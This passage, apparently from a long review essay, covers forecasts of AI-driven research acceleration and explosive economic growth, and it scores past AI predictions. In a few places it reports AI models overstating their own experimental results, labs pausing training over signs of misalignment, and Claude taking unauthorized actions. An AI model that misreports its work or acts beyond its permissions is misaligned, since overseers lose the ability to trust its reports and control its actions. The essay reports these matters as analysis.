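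Davidson argues that if AI did not supply much extra labour, the faster progress must mean that each unit of research effort produced more than people thought, unless Anthropic greatly increased its hiring or its computing for experiments. Higher returns to effort would make a runaway more likely once AI does take over the research. He considers both explanations, extra AI labour and higher returns, moderate evidence for an eventual runaway, but adds that "it could still go either way".

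### The AI Futures Model and its surprise

The AI Futures Project's model simulates AI progress month by month, with AI speeding up progress more as it takes over more of the work. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when this would arrive. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In August 2026 the group also began using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

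In a simple version of the speed-up method, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median was earlier, November 2027, while his two co-authors' medians were January 2029 and January 2030.

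In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents were improving faster than expected.

METR's estimate changed the forecasts much more. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Adding 80% of METR's measured increase, from 1 to 1.9, to the baseline of 1 gives about the same number.) They acknowledged that their model had not predicted this. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%.

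Other forecasters were surprised too. A few months earlier, Benjamin Todd had concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The group then used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. This means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

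| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that show a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

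The authors all expect this milestone in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought any errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from one company, and the most important source is METR's partly redacted report. Cotra, Davidson and Mowshowitz were responding to that report, so their articles don't add independent measurements.

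The February date is especially fragile. With Kokotajlo's settings, the filter discards more than 96% of the simulations, so the forecast comes from the few that remain. A result this unlikely could mean that the world is on one of the model's fastest paths, or that the model is wrong in some way that affects its predictions of what happens next. The predicted date moved later when the simulations were also required to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

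METR's estimate may also be wrong, and a small chance of error matters when the result is so surprising. Suppose a forecaster starts with the model's 4% and thinks METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real. If METR would also report it 10% of the time when it wasn't real, the forecaster should now give it a 25% chance:

(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25

If METR would make that mistake only 2% of the time, the answer is 63%. The AI Futures Project's forecast therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic has kept private. One reason to trust it is that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. Another is that six weeks earlier, Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

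### Two tests of AI as a researcher

AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR found that Anthropic's AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although the company's researchers saw "signs of life". Two experiments published in October 2026 tested different parts of this work.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designs the experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them and reports the results. The coding agent is the same for every model, which separates research judgement from programming ability. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of H100 time or last up to 120 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and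 compared the models with the best human attempt on each.

Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experimental computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. This matters for the bottleneck objection because halving the number of experiments a researcher needs helps as much as doubling the number of chips. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

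The headline figure is imprecise because it comes from only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The trend also changes only in how quickly the models matched the experts, while their final scores continue to double every 14.6 months. Both findings can be true if scores rise very slowly towards the end of an attempt. A slightly better model can then pass the experts' final score in half the time, so a small gain in ability appears as a large reduction in the computing needed.

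*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, recent leading models achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain. The models' own reports overstated the results.

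The two results are compatible because TasteVal gives the model a problem and a clear score, while InnovationEval leaves it to find a new idea. Deciding which problems are worth working on seems to be another weakness. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and other human researchers would agree on an estimated 77%.

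InnovationEval is also a demanding test, because Epoch AI compared the models with a single method that had already succeeded, and most human attempts to invent a training method fail too. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same problem and budget, without the answer. No one has made that comparison yet, so although the results show that AI can't reliably produce such an advance on demand, they don't show how far it is behind a typical researcher.

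Both experiments are consistent with METR's estimate, which describes people and AI working together. They matter more for the forecast that AI will replace the best human researchers in 2027, which requires AI to get much better at inventing methods and choosing problems within about a year. If it doesn't, people will still have to do part of the research, and their working hours will limit how fast it can go.

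### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies and governments could also choose to slow the loop. The AI Futures Project's dates don't account for this possibility, and its August forecasts assumed that developers would go as fast as technically feasible.

Developers have already begun to hold back some work. Heath (2026) reported in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement-learning run in August 2026 while it studied signs of misalignment in its models. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored AI. Anthropic also temporarily paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary.

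On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company would start training its next model in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, to improve its security and the model's alignment with human intentions. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety work.

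Another of Anthropic's measures targets the feedback loop itself. The company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. A fixed wait has more effect as the loop gets faster. If each doubling of software needed one new model, a 14-day wait would add about 8% to a six-month doubling and 17% to a 2.7-month one. If doublings took two weeks, the wait would halve the pace.

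So far these measures are small compared with the acceleration METR estimated. A six-week delay at one company would move a forecast for 2027 by six weeks at most, and by less if rivals keep going. On the same day, OpenAI backed the call for a slower pace, but AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that the company made no specific commitments.

The laws Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* could have a much larger effect. They would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. They would also have governments block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. But he rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build the technology first.

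## How fast could better AI change the physical economy?

Even if AI takes over most AI research, houses, power stations and medicines won't necessarily arrive any sooner. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet people haven't become 100 million times more productive. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Jones thinks AI may well raise that growth rate, but only gradually, because of what he calls weak links.

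### The weak-link argument

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger was lost because cold weather had made a rubber seal, the O-ring, brittle. It didn't matter how well the other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer later used the accident to model production in which many tasks all have to go right. In such production, the slowest or least reliable task limits the output.

The same thing can happen within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and Jones notes that they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so a machine that reads scans well makes the rest of their work more valuable. Pay falls when AI can do every task in a job, which Jones expects to happen to Uber drivers.

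Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 of them instant. The other 10 days remain, so the project goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in AI's share of the work can beat that. In general:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left unchanged + share accelerated ÷ how much faster it gets)

| AI does 90% of the work | The whole project goes |
|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.8 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 5.3 times faster |
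| 100 times faster | 9.2 times faster |
| Instantly | 10 times faster |

Once AI does its share ten times faster, a further tenfold improvement less than doubles the project's speed. In the last row of the table, cutting the remaining 10 days to five would double the speed.

### From one project to a whole economy

An economy can get around a weak link in two ways that a fixed project can't. People can replace some of what is still expensive with what has become cheap, and workers whose tasks disappear can move to the tasks that remain. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the first effect, here across all the tasks in the economy rather than between labour and computing in AI research.

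Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if AI makes some tasks free and unlimited. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, then:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and other inputs is 0.3, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. With the same σ, if all cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP, making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

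This calculation leaves the remaining tasks as they were. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses nearly the same model but lets all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks. That changes the exponent to 1 ÷ (1 − σ) and gives very different results.

| Share of the economy made free | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everybody moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everybody moves |
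|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |

With 90% of the economy automated, moving everyone to the remaining tasks multiplies the gain by ten, because each of those tasks gets ten times the workers and equipment. Some movement is realistic over a decade, but an accountant can't become an electrician in a month, and the formula assumes everyone is equally good at everything. The true gain should start near the "nobody moves" figures and rise as people retrain.

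Erdil and Besiroglu get their hundredfold rise from the bottom right of the table. They regard it as their weakest argument for very fast growth, partly because AI won't be unlimited. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The growth rate also depends on how long the rise takes, since a hundredfold rise means 58% a year over ten years but less than 10% a year over 50.

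### What drives each growth model

Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that almost all tasks could be automated without growth speeding up. In their example, firms automate a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated goods get cheaper, so people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever still needs human work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Farming, the classic case, has become far more productive and now makes up a tiny part of rich economies. In the paper's example, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income when hardly any tasks are left for them.

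Jones and Tonetti added historical data. They estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Automation raises productivity mainly because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in their main estimate. But their historical results rely on a shaky measurement, because they asked ChatGPT when each task was automated. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point minimum falls to 0.1.

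They then ran two simulations of the future. If machines keep improving at the average pace for American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

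The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that these simulations extrapolate from a past in which every machine had a narrow purpose. Jones and Tonetti list jobs they expect people to keep for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth depends on. He or she also expects the economy to be growing at least 30% a year by 2040. The remaining weak links would be things like energy, which machines can help to expand. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

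Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year. In their two stronger arguments for it, they treat AI as a workforce that can be expanded by spending money. One is that a richer economy can afford more AI workers and more research, which produces ideas that make every worker more productive. They estimate that this would keep growth accelerating even if doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by only about 60%.

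Their second argument doesn't depend on new ideas. If the computing to replace one worker costs $15,000, an economy that invests a fifth of its income can add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. The $15,000 is based on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. At ten times that estimate, the economy would have to invest its entire income, although chips are getting cheaper. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

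Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links spending on chips and research to the share of tasks AI can do, and links that share to economic output, part of which pays for more chips. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. They then made the model more conservative by assuming that displaced workers never find other work, that investors are unsure how far automation will go, and that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. It still produced 12% growth at 40% automation, about as fast as any East Asian economy grew in the twentieth century.

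The model's default settings also imply 23% growth in 2027 and ideal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025. Potlogea and Ho call the growth figure extremely unlikely, and say they aren't sure why the investment figure is so far from reality. One likely reason is that GATE lets software replace workers in every job, even without robots. The *GATE* paper concedes that the difference between manual and cognitive work probably matters. A commenter on *On not feeling the AGI* adds that GATE in effect has only one consumer good, which rules out Baumol's effect on what people buy.

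| Model | Assumption that matters most | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | Some essential tasks always need people | Steady |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | Machines improve at the average pace for business | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | All machines improve as fast as computers | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | An AI worker can do any job for about $15,000 | Over 30% a year |
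| GATE, default settings | Software can do any job without a robot | Over 20% a year at 30% automation |

The value of σ matters less than how soon machines can do physical work as cheaply as people, because σ only determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back everything else. None of these models forecasts the engineering needed to make machines that cheap.

### Where more intelligence stops helping

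In 2024 Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, suggested asking of each task how much being smarter would speed it up. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and a laboratory may gain just as little from more intelligence. He lists five things that can run short or get in the way:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
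- data, which particle physicists lack however clever they are
- complexity, because chaotic systems stay unpredictable
- people, with their laws, habits and governments
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects AI to find ways round many of these limits in time, for instance by designing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. He also thinks that a larger number of talented researchers could make biology's most important discoveries ten times as often. Bacteria's CRISPR system, for example, was known in the 1980s, but nobody used it to edit genes for another 25 years. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes his forecast that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

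Drug trials show how hard that would be. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. On 9 September 2026 it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. In the company's announcement, the lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Lungs scar slowly, and doctors have to follow patients long enough to see whether the drug helps.

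If a new drug normally takes ten years, six of them for trials and approval, an AI that made the other four instant would deliver it only 1.7 times as fast. But researchers can test many drugs at once. With ten times as many good candidates in trials, ten times as many drugs would reach patients each year, starting six years later. Amodei's tenfold forecast is possible even if no trial gets shorter, provided there are enough patients, doctors and money for the extra trials. If the AI he describes arrived in 2027, its first drugs would reach patients in about 2033.

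Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that gains in health could matter more to people than any effect on GDP. If so, slow clinical trials may be one of the most harmful weak links, and regulators can remove some of the delay. Amodei blames part of it on unnecessary bureaucracy.

Mathematics has no such wait. Damon Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems. Software can check a proof written in a formal language.

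### Adoption over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy only over decades. Narayanan argues that inventing better methods, developing products and spreading those products through organisations are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. Slow adoption also holds back the earlier stages, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which is why self-driving cars took decades.

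Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* treats their essay as the main contrast to *AI 2027*. The slow spread of earlier technologies supports the essay's view. Factories took about 40 years to adopt the electric motor widely, and Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that electric lighting and the personal computer each took 30 years to reach half of households.

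People are taking up AI much faster than that, though they don't yet use it for much of their work. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. According to Narayanan's slides, people used generative AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours at a time when 40% of American adults used it. If AI raises output in those hours by a quarter, productivity across the economy rises by about 0.1% to 0.9%.

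Companies show the same pattern. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. But in McKinsey's August survey, the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit was 37%, no higher than before.

The comparison with electricity may still be too pessimistic, because most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) adds that AI, unlike the steam engine, could speed up its own adoption by handling regulatory paperwork. Even with the paperwork done, a hospital would still need to know who is liable when the software misses a tumour.

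### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that physical growth could become very fast once AI can do all cognitive work. At first AI would direct human workers, perhaps through instructions in an earpiece. They estimate that each manual worker could produce twice as much, that better-run firms could triple output, and that twice as many people could do manual work once office jobs disappear. Together these changes would increase physical output by a factor of 12, which they round down to 10.

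Next, robots would take over the manual work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use the accounts of American manufacturers to estimate how fast such a system could copy itself. In 2022, these manufacturers produced value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and machines. If all of that output had been new factories and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to shorten this to roughly a year, and improvements in robots to make later doublings faster. By comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

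Binder also estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. His method uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, so it covers mines and power stations as well as factories. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* reports that his result holds even under heavy regulation.

Both estimates describe an economy that is already fully automated, and reaching that point could take most of the decade. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. That number would have to double nearly 11 times to match the American workforce of about 165 million. This would take 11 years at one doubling a year and more than 60 years at the recent pace. Companies could increase production faster at first by converting car factories, but Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that production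 would lag even if robots became fully capable overnight.

The new factories would also need power, and American power plants already wait years for a grid connection. A reader of *The industrial explosion* objects that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than its panels collect the energy needed to make new panels. Davidson and Hadshar think doublings in weeks or days are eventually possible, and the objection is stronger against those than against doublings in a year.

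The one-year estimate therefore seems plausible for a late stage that the world may not reach by 2036. The earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers, could begin sooner because it needs no new machines. But it depends on firms reorganising, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

### Jobs and growth by late 2026

So far AI has had little visible effect on employment. HRD America reported that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled. Fortune cites a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one for every 800 American workers. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than its past trend implies, so for now building AI may have created more jobs than using it has removed.

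Forecasts of AI's effect on growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year. AI Frontiers judged in May 2026 that the evidence favoured the sceptics, though not decisively, because pay gaps between occupations weren't narrowing and patents per researcher hadn't started to rise.

These data count against GATE's default forecast for 2027, but they are weak evidence for or against the other models. If AI can do only a small share of physical work, both the weak-link and the explosive models imply that GDP should hardly have changed yet.

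### The first signs of a break

GDP would probably be among the last measures to show a break from the weak-link pattern, and pay might show it earlier. As long as people do the essential remaining tasks, their work becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. If AI takes over those tasks too, wages should stop rising and then fall while output grows faster. In a simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, listed in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), full automation within 20 years raises growth to 18% a year and cuts wages by about 85%. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether pay gaps between occupations close faster than retraining could explain.

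Another early sign would be rapid adoption in hospitals, schools and the skilled trades, where rules and physical work have so far protected jobs. In science, AI Frontiers suggests looking for research output that rises with spending on computing rather than with the number of researchers. Other signs would be more patents per dollar of research and a higher success rate in clinical trials, since better drug candidates should fail less often.

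The key measure for robots is how long their number takes to double. A fall in that time from six years to three would be impressive, but it would not be a break if factories had to hire people at the same rate to build the robots. Robot output that kept doubling while the factories' workforce stayed flat would be much stronger evidence of a break.

By 2030, American growth could show which of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations is more accurate. It is still near 2% a year in the slow simulation and above 6% in the fast one. One year of high growth wouldn't settle the question, because building data centres adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive.

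## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been closest?

It will take years to tell the outlooks apart using growth figures, but tests of AI ability can settle a forecast within months. Since 2022, forecasters have made many predictions about AI for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare groups of forecasters. Most groups expected too little progress. Those who expected very fast progress came closest on what AI could do, but even they underestimated how much money AI companies would make.

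The widest comparison is by Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

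### Group by group

Todd was a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist. *Introducing LEAP* lists 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The table uses four questions. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. LiveCodeBench Pro has a section of difficult programming tasks. Revenue is annualised, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize.

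| Forecasters | FrontierMath | Hard programming tasks, end of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | AI solves a Millennium problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | – | Below 23% | $90 billion | – |
| LEAP's experts | 23% of them expected saturation by 2030 | 14% | – | 60% chance by 2040 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2024 | – | – | – | About 2054 |
| Public | 6% of them expected saturation by 2030 | Below 23% | – | – |
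| Todd | 32% at end of 2026 | 23% | $225 billion for all leading companies | 7% chance by end of 2027 |
| *AI 2027* | – | – | $38 billion for the largest company in September | – |
| Company leaders | – | – | – | AI at Nobel-winner level by 2027 |
| Trend of threefold growth a year | – | – | $58 billion | – |
| Outcome | 94% in September 2026 | 33% or 53% at end of 2025 | $100 billion by July | September 2026 |

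The trend row takes the two companies' revenue at the end of 2024 and triples it twice. That revenue was $6.4 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Many forecasters in that survey had expected revenue to double or triple each year, but it grew 4.8-fold in 2025.

Most forecasters also expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It reached that length in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October.

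No question in the table has an answer from every group. Company leaders hardly appear because they seldom give checkable figures, so Todd's verdict on them is based on vaguer statements than his verdicts on the other groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own reports confirm that most forecasts were too low. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on the hard programming tasks to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% almost immediately. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%; the difference may be because the problems on the test change over time. A comment on the institute's post adds that the hard section had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five.

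The reports give less support to Todd's ranking of the groups. On LEAP, experts and superforecasters usually make similar forecasts, and when they differ, experts expect somewhat more progress. The public differs more from the experts, and its forecasts implied less progress than theirs in 71% of cases.

Superforecasters did clearly worse than specialists on AI in an earlier tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists gave 24.6%.

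Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about some physical technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists said $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

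### The proofs of 2026

The largest errors were about mathematics. More than a thousand researchers with papers at leading AI conferences answered a survey in December 2024. Their median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054.

AI solved one 21 months later. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. A computer has checked every step of the proof. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

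The researchers' median forecast was 29 years, about 17 times too long. LEAP's experts did better, though they answered later and their question was easier because it counted "substantially assist" as well as "solve". LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put the question to 277 experts in August and September 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report a median probability of 60% by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over the 15 years, and AI did it in the first year. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter giving 30% or less.

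A stricter question on the forecasting site Metaculus shows how much the wording matters. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median prediction from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The 2026 proofs don't settle that question until a journal publishes one, and a proof guided by a mathematician may never count.

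Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict this, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### How well did *AI 2027* do?

The AI Futures Project calculates a pace for each numerical prediction with a date in its scenario. A pace of 100% means that real-world progress matched the scenario, and 50% means that it was half as fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised that estimate to 70–90%.

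These figures depend on how the group combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions graded in February were about computing, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging within each category first gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The rise between February and August may also be partly due to the method, because the group dropped some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of the scenario's worst misses was for that date. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85%, but the score reached only 74.5%. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but his verdict isn't independent, because he takes the 70–90% figure from its authors.

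An error in one of the original graphs makes part of the record ambiguous. By the end of 2025, METR's time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the graph.

Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, compared with the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with a predicted $38 billion.

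The scenario did worse on how governments and the public would react. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026, but as of August there was no sign of that. The forecasters consider public concern about AI their biggest error, because they expected it to rise and the survey they had chosen showed no increase. They also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the best American companies were within about two months of each other.

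A scenario describes one path, so readers can easily mistake it for a firmer forecast than its writers intended. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. They moved those dates even later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Lifland and colleagues estimate that by November the AI-driven speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario.

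### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, published a forecast known as "biological anchors". She used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that its premises were "impressively correct" and its conclusion about twenty years too late. Computing grew roughly as Cotra expected. Her main mistake was to assume that algorithms would improve too slowly. The method is a division, which makes it very sensitive to that figure:

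years to wait = factors of ten still needed ÷ factors of ten gained each year

Suppose AI needs 12 more orders of magnitude of effective computing, and growth in computing supplies 0.2 of an order of magnitude a year over the long run. If better algorithms halve the computing required every two and a half years, they add 0.12 a year, and the wait is 37.5 years. If they halve it every eight months, they add 0.45 a year, and the wait is 18.5 years. Starting from 2020, the wait would end in 2057 in the first case and 2038 in the second.

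In the comments on the retrospective, a reader suggests another explanation, that social pressure determined Cotra's forecast and that she would have adjusted some other number to keep the date respectable. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, replies that she used the only study of algorithmic progress that existed. The reader points out that when Cotra later shortened her forecast, she listed about five changes to the model, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She could therefore have reached an earlier date originally, but the changes don't explain why she didn't.

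It is also too early to call the forecast twenty years late, because AI of the kind Cotra described hasn't clearly arrived. The retrospective compares her date with what well-informed people expect now. If progress stalled in 2027, a date in the 2050s could look reasonable again.

### Why most forecasts were too low

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd attributes his errors to forecasting a pace between the old trend and the new one. Many other careful forecasters probably erred for the same reason.

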